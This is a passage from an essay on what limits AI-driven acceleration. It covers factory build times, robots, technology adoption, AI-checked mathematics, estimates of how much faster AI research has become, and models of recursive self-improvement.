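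Companies usually avoid such delays by starting work on the plant early. In the averages from Sertkaya and colleagues, 42 months pass between the start of Phase 3 and approval, which is about enough time to set up a plant. That is a gamble, though, because 42% of drugs that enter Phase 3 are never approved. If the plant takes five years, the company has to start during Phase 2, and only about one in five drugs that enter Phase 2 is approved. Because of this risk, companies usually postpone the more expensive parts of process design until late trials, according to *Industry-defined opportunities for advancing big data capabilities in biopharmaceutical manufacturing*.

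AI that predicted trial results well would speed up manufacturing, because companies could commit to a plant sooner. Faster trials would leave less time to build the plant before approval. If Phase 3 took 15 months and review took 8, a plant started at the beginning of Phase 3 would be ready about a year and a half after approval. For many drugs, companies can avoid this delay by using an existing factory or hiring one.

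### Why new factories take years

The table compares typical times with one actual case, the first Arizona factory of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. The company announced the factory in May 2020 and began high-volume production there in late 2024. The five-year figure for a vaccine plant comes from *Vaccine Production in Africa*, which adds that a country's first plant needs extra preparation time.

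| Product | What the time covers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Antibody medicine | Gene to application for a first trial | 6 months |
| New vaccine | Process transfer and new plant | 3–4 years |
| Vaccine plant | Design to approval | About 5 years |
| TSMC chips in Arizona | Announcement to high-volume production | About 4.5 years |

The five years for the vaccine plant cover design, buying equipment, construction, checking that the equipment works, test production and approval. Design is mostly thinking, and so is much of the paperwork. Buying equipment is mostly waiting for suppliers to build and ship it. Each test run takes as long as the production process itself, and the company has to repeat the runs until the results are consistent.

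A chip factory has an extreme version of this problem. A silicon wafer usually takes around three months to go through the factory, so engineers who change an early step may have to wait that long to see the full effect on finished chips. Eight such rounds, one after another, would take two years. AI could save a year by finding the right change in four rounds instead of eight. Engineers can also measure wafers partway through, and better models would help them learn more from those measurements.

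A finished factory may still produce little. The Swedish battery company Northvolt produced the first cell at its main factory in December 2021, but its output was still far below plan when it went bankrupt in March 2025. Making millions of battery cells with few defects is much harder than making one good cell, and a company has to keep paying for the factory while it learns how.

Governments are trying to shorten the process too. President Trump said in an executive order that new US drug plants can take five to ten years, according to Pharma Manufacturing's *FDA’s program to speed up US manufacturing buildouts is short on detail*. The FDA responded with PreCheck, a programme that offers companies early feedback on new plants. In early 2026 the FDA received more than 80 requests to take part and chose seven. Early feedback can prevent a company from building something the FDA later rejects,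 but it doesn't make construction faster.

Prefabrication can speed up plant construction. *Vaccine Production in Africa* describes plants whose rooms or equipment units are built and partly tested at another site, so contractors can work on the building and the equipment at the same time. Like the six-month schedule for antibodies, this shortens the critical path by overlapping steps, and companies were doing it before current AI systems existed.

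### Could robots do the physical work?

General-purpose robots are the most direct answer to these limits. If a robot could do whatever a builder or a technician does, companies could add physical labour by buying machines instead of training people. In *AI is not a normal technology*, theahura (2026) sees no reason why AI couldn't learn any particular human task, including physical ones. Companies can pay people to record themselves doing the task and add the recordings to the next training run.

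Robots could speed up physical work even if they were no faster than people. A construction site that operates 50 hours a week is idle 70% of the time, and robots working around the clock could put in more than three times as many hours. The building would not go up three times as fast, because deliveries, inspections and the time concrete takes to harden would still limit the schedule, but the gain could be large.

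So far, the new robots have done narrow jobs. In November 2025 the robot maker Figure reported that its humanoid robots had loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts at a BMW factory in South Carolina in about 1,250 hours of operation. This shows that they can do useful work on a real production line, but not that BMW made cars faster or opened a production line sooner. Loading parts is also much more repetitive than installing pipes in a half-finished building.

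Robots are supposed to speed up the build-up of manufacturing capacity, but producing them at scale also requires a build-up. Robot makers need factories, and so do their suppliers of motors, gears and batteries. Companies worldwide installed 542,000 industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics, only slightly more than in 2021. Most of these robots repeat a fixed task. The next table shows how long it would take to build 100 million general-purpose robots, roughly one for every 36 workers in the world, if none wore out. The starting points and growth rates are hypothetical.

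| Robots built in the first year | If output doubles every year | If output doubles every two years |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10 years | 17 years |
| 1 million | 7 years | 11 years |

A tenfold head start saves three to six years, and doubling output every year instead of every two years saves four to seven. The doubling time will depend partly on how much robots help to build more robots and robot factories. If they do most of that work, growth could accelerate. If one component still needs a specialised plant that takes four years to open, that plant will limit growth for a while. Robots are therefore a plausible way to overcome many physical bottlenecks in the 2030s and 2040s, but they can't do much to help a company open a factory in 2028.

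### Why adoption might stay at human speed

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that AI will transform the economy over decades. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. The essay separates four steps. Invention produces new AI methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns them into products people can use. Adoption is the decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider spread of its use through the economy. In the essay, "invention" means an advance in AI itself, while in the innovation pipeline it could be a drug that AI helped to find.

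Each step from a capable model to widespread use limits how fast AI can spread. Companies may need years to turn the model into a reliable product, especially where mistakes are dangerous. People then have to learn how to use it. Finally, organisations have to redesign jobs and procedures, as factories did after electrification, and sometimes legislators have to change the law. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, expect individual habits to change slowly but predictably. Institutions are less predictable. American air traffic control still uses mid-20th-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernising are obvious.

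The steps also depend on one another. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan argues that AI has learned most of what it can from the internet and now has to learn by doing. If so, slow adoption also slows innovation, because developers can't find out how a product fails until people use it. Self-driving cars took decades partly for this reason.

Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, draws on a century of sociology to describe how people take up new tools. Early adopters show what is possible, others try it, and most people wait until the benefits are obvious. Hybrid corn, the classic case, raised yields by 15% on the same land with the same equipment. Yet Beck, in *Reflexive AI usage is now a baseline expectation at Shopify*, notes that it took almost 20 years from the first seed company in 1926 to cover 90% of the US Corn Belt. A cautious farmer who wants to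 see how the new seed does on a neighbour's land has to wait for the annual harvest.

People often say that medical research takes 17 years to reach practice. When Morris, Wooding and Grant reviewed 23 papers on such delays in 2011, they found few they could compare, because researchers had measured different things between different points in time. A delay that starts with a laboratory discovery includes the clinical trials. One that starts with a published trial covers only the time doctors take to change what they do, which is the adoption part. The 17-year figure is therefore good evidence that the whole process is long, but we can't use it to work out how much time faster adoption would save.

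### Is AI itself spreading quickly?

AI products should be adopted quickly, since they need no local factories or delivery. Costis Maglaras of Columbia Business School says that a start-up in Mumbai can use a model 12 hours after a laboratory in San Francisco launches it. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, and Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* concludes that people are adopting AI faster than most technologies in history. It also finds that adoption has been getting faster from one technology to the next.

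Narayanan and Kapoor reply that "deployment is not diffusion". Giving people access to a tool doesn't mean they use it much, or for anything important. The number of ChatGPT users had apparently only doubled a year after it reached 100 million. In an American Medical Association survey, 12% of doctors said in 2024 that they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% in 2023.

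More recent figures show that AI use is widespread but shallow. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that 62% of people used generative AI in May 2026, but only a quarter of those users did so every day. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which draws on a US Census Bureau survey, found that 18% of firms were using AI between November 2025 and January 2026. Of those firms, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions, such as sales.

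Productivity could rise a lot if more people used existing AI systems, and for more of their work, even if the systems didn't improve. Narayanan's slides cite an earlier estimate that 40% of US adults used generative AI, but only for 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours, which would raise labour productivity by 0.125% to 0.875%. These numbers imply that AI makes an hour of work 25% more productive. If everyone used it for half of their work hours with the same benefit, productivity would rise by 12.5%.

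One of Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples shows that adoption can also speed up suddenly. For almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason before they answer, less than 1% of ChatGPT users chose them on any given day. With GPT-5, OpenAI automated the choice, and use of reasoning models rose dramatically without anyone having to retrain the users. Some barriers to adoption, like this one, are just poor product design, which software companies can fix for everyone at once.

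AI could also help with the learning that Vinsel describes. Unlike a printed manual, an AI adviser can answer a farmer's questions about using a new seed in their soil, and a hospital could give every nurse an AI tutor for a new device. OpenAI already sends engineers to work with the tractor maker John Deere and with farmers on personalised advice about pesticides. But people who understand a product won't necessarily rely on it. In *AI Adoption in Organizations*, Yalcinkaya and Bidwell (2026) distinguish between an employee's willingness to use AI, the company's decision to buy it, and how much the employee uses it. They find that meaningful use depends on redesigning processes and roles, so a tutor alone may achieve little.

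Much more capable AI would not remove the remaining limits, according to a Citadel Securities analysis discussed in Offsetting Behaviour's *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026), because organisations won't adopt AI at an accelerating rate even if AI systems improve themselves. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that the effects may be gradual at first, but objects that a slow start doesn't make AI continuous with earlier technologies. The objection is reasonable, because electricity could not run a company. If AI systems could, a new firm staffed mostly by AI would have no old habits to change and could take customers from firms that adapt slowly. But such a firm would still need permits, equipment and customers who trust it.

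Narayanan now states the argument with a condition. In a July 2026 talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, he said the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) wrote in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that after identifying a bottleneck, analysts should ask whether institutions can remove it. They cite resistance to self-driving cars, which are safer than human drivers, as a case where protecting existing arrangements impedes progress.

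### Equipment that lasts for decades

Some adoption is slow even when everybody agrees that the new technology is better. An airliner may stay in service for about 25 years. If an airline's aircraft are evenly spread in age and it replaces each one at the end of its life, it replaces 4% of its fleet a year, and a better model takes 12.5 years to make up half of the fleet. Because the old aircraft are already paid for, replacing one early is worthwhile only if the new one saves more than it costs to buy, which a small improvement in fuel use rarely does.

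Suppose a new aircraft design flies 10% farther on the same fuel, and so burns 9% less over the same distance. If an airline has replaced a fifth of its fleet after five years, its total fuel use has fallen by only 1.8%. Routing software that cut fuel use by 2% on every flight would save more than that as soon as the airline installed it. AI can therefore help much sooner where it improves equipment that people already own.

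The engineer Karthik Duraisamy guesses that AI can address 30% of the bottleneck in aviation, which illustrates how much such physical limits matter. He divides what slows down a field into five parts: deep insight, routine labour, experiments and data, infrastructure and capital, and verification, which includes regulation. AI mainly speeds up the first two, along with parts of experiments and verification. If the work AI can speed up makes up 30% of the bottleneck, the overall speedup can't exceed 1/0.7, or about 1.43 times.

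A share of 50% would double the speed, and 70% would make it 3.3 times as fast. It is also unclear what the 30% is a share of. Amdahl's law uses shares of time, while capital is mostly a matter of money. A company that can't afford a test aircraft has a different problem from one that has to wait two years for it. Duraisamy acknowledges that the five parts are not independent and that their proportions could change once AI passes some threshold.

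The calculation also assumes that AI doesn't speed up the other 70%. If robots, better simulations and simpler rules made that part just 1.5 times as fast, the overall speedup would be 2.1 instead of 1.43. This is a bigger gain than raising the share that AI can make instantaneous from 30% to 50%. On the other hand, Duraisamy's list of obstacles includes replacing fleets, which may take longer than everything else. If a new airliner takes ten years to develop and AI removes three of them, development is 1.43 times as fast. But the total time until the new model makes up half of the fleet falls from 22.5 years to 19.5, a speedup of 1.15.

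Duraisamy's claim that aviation will under no circumstances become ten times as fast is reasonable for the next generation of airliners, because certification still requires test flights and airlines will keep most of the aircraft they have. The claim is less convincing as a permanent limit, because robots might eventually build aircraft so cheaply that airlines replace them much more often.

### Good ideas and disappointing growth

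If the stages after invention hold back progress, we would expect economic data to show firms producing plenty of ideas while growth stays flat. US firms have roughly tripled their research spending since 1977, but growth in sales per worker has hardly changed. Many economists conclude that ideas are getting harder to find. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* by linking patents to census records of US firms from 1977 to 2021.

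They found that neither the link from research spending to ideas nor the link from ideas to growth had weakened. Patents per research dollar rose, and so did the number of patents weighted by citations. A firm that spent 10% more on research got about 2.6% more patents in the late 1970s and about 4.8% more by the 2010s. Firms whose patents grew faster also had faster growth in sales per worker, and this relationship was strongest in the most recent years. But the growth that firms had in common regardless of their own patents declined, particularly after 2002.

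A separate Census Bureau working paper on manufacturing, *The Rising Returns to R&D*, also finds that research has become more productive. But it concludes that new research becomes obsolete sooner as rivals overtake it. AI could make this worse. If every company invents faster, each may have to invent more just to keep its customers, and the economy would gain less than the companies' own results suggest.

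These findings fit the idea that something after invention holds growth back, but they don't identify it. Patents cover only some ideas, and the ones that firms don't patent may have become harder to find. Fort and colleagues also can't rule out that firms benefit less than they used to from other firms' ideas. Such a diffusion problem is a leading candidate in *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a think tank where Goldschlag works. The paper's other candidates are slower workforce growth, and regulation and lobbying that protect large companies.

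If slow diffusion between firms is the cause, AI could help, since a small company can rent the same model as the market leader. A reader replying to EIG adds that one AI system can pass on everything it has learned to another in seconds. But leading firms are adopting AI first. In the census survey, 50% to 60% of very large firms in information, finance and professional services used it, compared with 18% of all firms, so for now AI may be widening the gap between leading firms and the rest.

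## Do bottlenecks remain when every stage runs on computers?

Software, mathematics and AI research need no patients, test flights or new drug plants, so AI could in principle speed up every stage of their pipelines. Some stages still lag, but by very different amounts. Over six months in 2026, people and AI systems solved famous mathematical problems at 16 times the earlier record rate. By the best outside estimate, AI research at Anthropic has become about twice as fast. Much of the difference comes from how easily a computer can check a result and how much computing power an experiment needs.

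### Finding flaws and fixing them

Removing a security flaw from a program takes several stages. A researcher or an AI system finds it. The maintainers confirm that it is real, write a fix and test whether the fix breaks anything else. Users are safer only after they install the new version.

AI has sped up the discovery of security flaws so much that fixes have fallen behind. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its models have found. When the security firm VulnCheck reviewed it, the ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Only about 4% of the total had been fixed. If maintainers fixed 200 a month and received no new reports, clearing the rest would take about two years. But many of the reports may have been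 recent, in which case we can infer little from the low share about how fast maintainers work.

Fixing flaws can speed up too. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more flaws in October 2026 than in any earlier full year, and that the company credits language models for the increase. Microsoft controls its own code, pays people to repair it and already sends out monthly updates, while many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers, who have to work out which of the incoming reports matter. The backlog in Anthropic's ledger may therefore have more to do with staffing and organisation than with any limit on how fast someone can repair a program.

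An AI system can write a fix for a software flaw and run the program's tests in minutes. But tests cover only the cases somebody thought of, so a maintainer still has to judge whether the fix could cause trouble elsewhere. A hospital may also postpone installing the update until it has checked that its equipment will still work. Fixing software is quicker than testing a drug, but review and installation still depend on people.

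### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics provides a much stricter test. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in the previous six months. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any year was four. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, used internal Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem. At this rate the list would run out in about a year, so the pace partly reflects a large stock of old problems that AI had suddenly become able to solve.

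On 6 October, OpenAI released an internal model's work on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 63% of the results are full solutions and another 27% solve special cases. An expert might normally need weeks to check one long proof, so hundreds arriving at once would have created a huge backlog.

Lean, a programming language for proofs, can automate most of that work. Someone writes the theorem and every step of its proof in Lean, and a small program checks that each step follows logically from earlier ones. If the program accepts the proof, the theorem is true as written, regardless of the proof's length or who produced it. About 42% of OpenAI's results came with a complete Lean proof, which leaves roughly 216 for experts to read.

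According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI withdrew three of the remaining manuscripts the day after the release because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that relied on it, and it revised 14 others. Lean is designed to catch such errors. AI can now also translate ordinary proofs into Lean, which is changing mathematics, according to Quanta Magazine's weekly dispatch *Transformation*. If AI keeps getting better at this translation, checking will speed up along with proving.

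Lean cannot check whether a formal statement expresses the theorem mathematicians intended. For example, someone might try to prove a fact about all numbers of a certain kind, but mistakenly define that kind so that no such numbers exist. Lean would accept the proof, because any claim about every member of an empty set is true. Four days after OpenAI's release, Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A person has to read the statements to check this, but they are usually far shorter than their proofs.

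People also make proofs easier to understand. In November 2026 the computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song solved a problem that had been open for decades by finding a method that computes the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network, in time proportional to the network's size and without random choices. Scott Aaronson's blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". The three researchers verified, simplified and clarified the result, so people still did the testing stage of the pipeline and prepared the result for others to use.

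Using the results may take longer than checking them. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that he knows of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's 372 results. He has no doubt that mathematicians could do many new things with the ideas if they understood them, though he accepts that people could also leave the understanding to AI. Checking a proof in Lean doesn't explain why it works, so mathematicians may now have more correct theorems than they have time to learn from.

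### What uneven skills do to total speed

AI research is harder to speed up than mathematics because it involves many kinds of work, and AI is much better at some than others. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates how often coding agents finish the tasks that the company's researchers give them without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results:

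| Task | Earlier rate | Latest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | – | 79% (August to mid-October) |
| Writing code that runs and serves models | – | 25% (August to mid-October) |

Researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so the increases don't show exactly how much the agents improved.

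Suppose a project consists of equal amounts of monitoring and serving code. Agents do their successful tasks instantly, and people redo the failures at the usual speed. People then still do 21% of the monitoring and 75% of the coding, or 48% of the total, so the project goes 2.1 times as fast. Coding now makes up 78% of the remaining work. If agents succeeded at all of the monitoring, the speedup would rise only to 2.7, and a tenfold speedup would also require them to succeed at 80% of the coding.

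Checking the agent's work reduces these gains. If a task takes a person three hours and an agent succeeds 46% of the time, the person's average time per task falls to 1.6 hours, a speedup of 1.85. If someone also has to spend 20 minutes checking whether the agent succeeded, the speedup falls to about 1.5. With 20 minutes of checking per result, the speedup could not exceed nine even if the agent never failed.

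Long projects need help more often than single tasks. If a project has four consecutive tasks, each with a 46% chance of success, and failures are independent, agents will finish all four unaided only 4% of the time. A failure on Friday evening may hold up the project until someone returns on Monday, however fast the agent is. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reports that people intervened at least once in more than half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI also expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort, which is the Baumol effect within a single company.

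Some old bottlenecks are disappearing. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Fewer people came in 2026 because agents could help them, and one team stopped holding the sessions. AI may also be starting to contribute ideas. According to The Rundown AI, the researchers OpenAI interviewed said that the ideas they discussed for GPT-6 Astra came from people, but that the company's coding agent helped produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

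### How much faster AI research has become

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had staff inside Anthropic for eleven weeks to study the overall effect. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did before October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central figure as 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI explains about 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7.

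The confidence interval understates the uncertainty in these figures. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, and progress on well-defined tasks may not carry over to messier ones. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the main conclusion.

Anthropic's own index shows that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, The Rundown AI reports. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad instruction under human supervision. As a rough comparison, if Claude did that work instantly and nothing else changed, Amdahl's law would allow a speedup of only 1.35 times. METR's higher figure is still plausible because Claude also helps with work that people lead.

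### The dispute over AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes much larger gains. In the scenario, AI research goes 5, 25, 250 and finally 2,000 times as fast as it would with people alone as AI systems pass a series of milestones.

Critics objected that this ignores Amdahl's law. Suppose AI research consists of 200 activities, and AI becomes vastly better than people at 150 of them and moderately better at 40, but gives little help with the other 10. If each takes up 0.1% of the work, those 10 make up 1%, and research can go at most 100 times as fast. That would rule out the last two milestones.

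The scenario's defenders reply that its milestones already require AI to be good enough at its weakest skill. An AI system counts as a "superhuman AI researcher" only if it can do the whole job of the best human researcher, including any task that would otherwise be a bottleneck. It also works about 30 times as fast and runs as many copies. Even if it is no better than a person at the ten difficult activities, it does them in a thirtieth of the time. If everything else were instantaneous, the maximum speedup would then be 3,000 instead of 100.

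The reply is right about the arithmetic, but it makes the milestone harder to reach, because an AI system that was superhuman at 190 activities and poor at ten would not qualify. The disagreement is therefore mostly about timing. *AI 2027* estimates that people working without AI would need 1.5 to 10 years to get from an AI that can do all coding to one that can do all research. Critics expect this step to take longer, because research includes skills such as choosing experiments, and perhaps also work that no machine-learning expert does. OpenAI's success rates of 79% and 25% suggest that skills will remain uneven for at least part of that period.

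The reply also applies only to work that speeds up when AI thinks faster. A training run that takes a month on the available chips still takes a month, even if the AI that designed it works 30 times as fast as a person.

### Scarce chips and experiments that have to wait

AI companies use most of their research computing power for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. If AI produces ten times as many ideas worth testing but the number of chips only triples each year, some ideas will have to wait for chips, just as drugs wait for clinical trials.

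OpenAI's experience suggests that chips are already scarce. In August 2026, new security rules cut the computing power allocated to one class of models by 59% in a week. Researchers quickly put about 85% of the freed computing power to use on other models. In a survey, the median OpenAI researcher would have given up 40% of the team's staff to keep the best coding agents, but only 30% of its computing power. The question was hypothetical, but the answers suggest that losing computing power would hurt researchers with good agents more than losing colleagues.

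Still, nobody knows how tightly chips limit research. Cunningham and colleagues cite one attempt to estimate how well researchers can replace experimental computing power, and they call it inconclusive. AI might reduce the need for chips by choosing more informative experiments or stopping bad ones early. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year.

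Even with more chips, some experiments would still have to be done one after another. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds. If each round of an AI project takes four weeks and depends on the results of the last, a laboratory can complete 13 rounds a year, whether it runs ten or ten thousand experiments in each round.

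A large team of AI researchers also has to avoid duplicating work. Copies of a model have an advantage because they can share code and results without years of training, but they also tend to have the same biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

In Trammell's model, useful research effort is the lesser of the total effort available and the amount that current tools can divide up and coordinate. Better tools, such as faster chips or software for managing teams of agents, raise the second amount. If the tools improve as fast as research effort grows, they cause no delay. If they improve more slowly than effort but faster than the technology itself, progress still accelerates without limit, but later. If they can only keep up with ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once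 but not keep raising it. Nobody has measured which case applies. Trammell proposes testing this by giving growing numbers of AI agents the same research problem and seeing when extra agents stop helping.

### Could AI research speed itself up without limit?

Better AI can find better algorithms, which make AI better still. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this loop would keep accelerating even if a company added no researchers or chips. The answer depends on how much AI improves when algorithms do, how much better AI adds to research effort, and how much extra effort improves algorithms. Each effect is measured as the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. Progress accelerates by itself if the product of these three numbers is greater than one.

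If AI speeds up AI research enough, progress could become self-sustaining, with each gain in capabilities leading to another at least as large. By one estimate, this requires research productivity to rise by at least 15% for every one-point increase in AI capabilities on an index from Epoch AI. Since companies introduced coding agents, the rise has been about 9%, so the loop is too weak to sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger. A loop of this strength still amplifies progress. Each gain brings a further gain about 0.6 times as large (9% divided by 15%), then another 0.36 times as large, and so on, for a total of about 2.5 times the original gain.

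The loop may also strengthen for a while and then weaken. Suppose training a model requires two computations that each use half of the chips' time, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cuts that computation's time to zero, training becomes only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes "growth spurts". They expect the largest gains where checking takes few resources, such as making existing models run faster, and smaller ones in designing new kinds of models.

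*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli 2026) distinguishes two kinds of progress that the loop needs. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much work AI does per unit of computing power. Suppose a company has enough chips to run 10,000 AI researchers. If AI learns to do more tasks but needs as much computing power as before, there are still only 10,000 AI researchers to share the work. If AI becomes more efficient but learns no new tasks, the tasks that only people can do limit the pace of research.

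A lasting acceleration therefore requires both of these ratios to exceed one:

$$r_E = \frac{g_\nu}{g_R} \qquad\qquad r_C = \frac{k\,s\,g_h}{(1-\sigma)\,g_R}$$

Here $g_\nu$ is the growth rate of efficiency and $g_R$ that of research effort, which Tadepalli measures by the number of staff at AI companies. In the second ratio, $g_h$ is the growth rate of the length of the longest tasks AI can do, $s$ is the share of that growth due to better software, and $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks. $k$ relates the length of tasks AI can do to the amount of work it can automate. If $k$ is 1.31, as Tadepalli estimates, each doubling of task length lets AI do about 60% of the work that only people could do before.

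Efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, so $r_E$ is 1.07, barely enough to meet the efficiency condition. The capability ratio is 3.45. Tadepalli then varied all the inputs 200,000 times within plausible ranges. Both conditions held in 49% of cases, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. Efficiency had the lower ratio in 80% of cases.

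Tadepalli points out that the 49% depends on which ranges one considers plausible, so it isn't the probability of an explosion. The more useful result is that knowing exactly how fast efficiency is improving would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. The growth of task lengths gets much more attention, but knowing its rate would remove almost none of that uncertainty.

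Tadepalli's result is compatible with that of Cunningham and colleagues, who ask whether today's partly automated loop is already strong enough. Tadepalli asks whether it would become strong enough if past trends continued. Tadepalli also counts only the chips that run AI researchers, not those needed for experiments and training. If chips for experiments and training are essential and scarce, both conditions could hold without an explosion.

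### When can a computer do the checking?

A computer can take over the checking if someone can write down what counts as success and the computer already has all the information it needs to decide. The share of checking that meets these conditions varies by field.

| Output | What a computer can check | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Proof in Lean | Whether every step follows | Whether it proves the intended theorem |
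| Fix for a security flaw | Whether the program passes its tests | Whether it breaks something nobody tested |
| New training method | Whether it works in small experiments | Whether it works in a full-size model |
| New medicine | Whether the molecule should bind to its target | Whether patients get better |

A low success rate is tolerable when checking is cheap. OpenAI's model tried about 4,000 problems and fully solved around 6%, or one in 17. Leech and colleagues put the computing cost of each result very roughly at \$100 to \$1,000. If failed attempts cost the same, each full solution cost between \$1,700 and \$17,000. A Phase 2 trial costs an average of \$21 million per drug, so at the same success rate each effective drug would require about \$360 million in trials, and patients would have taken 16 drugs that didn't work.

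Automatic checks also give AI systems more to learn from, since they can attempt a problem thousands of times and find out each time whether they succeeded. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think AI could improve rapidly at tasks that are easy to check without improving as much at the rest, so progress in mathematics and coding might not spread to the whole economy. But AI can still fail at tasks that are easy to check. Engineers can quickly measure whether a program serves a model correctly and fast, yet OpenAI's agents succeeded at this kind of work only 25% of the time.

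AI research falls between mathematics and medicine, because its tests run on computers but can be very expensive. The severity of the bottleneck depends largely on how well small experiments predict results in large models, just as drug research depends on how well laboratory tests predict results in patients. If the predictions are good, AI can screen thousands of ideas on a modest number of chips. Otherwise, every promising idea needs its own large training run, and a laboratory can test only a few each year, however many ideas it has.

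## Can work be reorganised around the fast stage?

People can reorganise their work when one stage speeds up, whereas Amdahl's law assumes that they keep doing the same work in the same order. They can do more of the work that has become faster, start one stage before the previous one ends, or drop a stage. In the five-stage example, instant invention cuts the time from idea to widespread use from 15 years to 11. Overlapping some of the other stages cuts it to nine years, and also halving the testing time cuts it to six.

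### Doing more work in the same time

When Gustafson criticised Amdahl's law in 1988, Sandia National Laboratories had a computer with 1,024 processors. In three of its simulation programs, 0.4% to 0.8% of the work was sequential. For a problem of fixed size, Amdahl's law would then limit the computer to about 110 to 200 times the speed of a single processor. Gustafson reported speedups of 1,016 to 1,021. People with a bigger computer rarely run the same problem faster. They simulate it in finer detail, which adds a lot of parallel work but hardly any sequential work, such as loading the program. The resulting formula is

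$$S = s + (1-s)N$$

where $s$ is the share of time that goes on work nobody has sped up, $N$ is how many times faster the rest has become, and $S$ is how many times more work people do in the same period.

Suppose a chemist spends one day a week in the laboratory and four on calculations, and AI makes the calculations ten times as fast. The same work now takes 1.4 days instead of five, which is 3.6 times as fast, as Amdahl's law predicts. But if the chemist still spends four days a week on calculations, those days now achieve what used to take 40. The chemist then does 0.2 + 0.8 × 10 = 8.2 times as much work each week as before.

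Shi (1996) argues in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* that the two laws are identical, and the example shows why. The new week's work would once have taken 41 days, 40 of them for calculation. With 40/41 as calculation's share, Amdahl's formula also gives a speedup of 8.2.

The week still lasts five days, so Gustafson's law describes an increase in output, not a faster project. It also assumes that the slow work doesn't grow. That is true if the chemist calculates ten times as much about each molecule and still tests one a week. But if the chemist designs ten times as many molecules and wants to test them all, the laboratory work also grows tenfold.

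### Overlapping the stages

A company can build its factory while trials are running, and a regulator can read the data as they arrive. The table shows what happens if approval and manufacturing both take place during the six years of testing. Each row adds a change to the row above.

| Change | Years from idea to use | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 1 |
| Approval and manufacturing run during testing | 13 | 1.15 |
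| Invention is instant | 9 | 1.67 |
| Testing takes half as long | 6 | 2.5 |

The overlap saves two years with or without AI, but two years is a larger share of an 11-year total than of a 15-year one, so overlapping becomes more valuable as AI speeds up other stages. Overlapping can't shorten the critical path, which in the last row is three years of testing followed by three of adoption. If AI cut testing to one year, approval and manufacturing would no longer fit within the testing period unless they also overlapped with each other.

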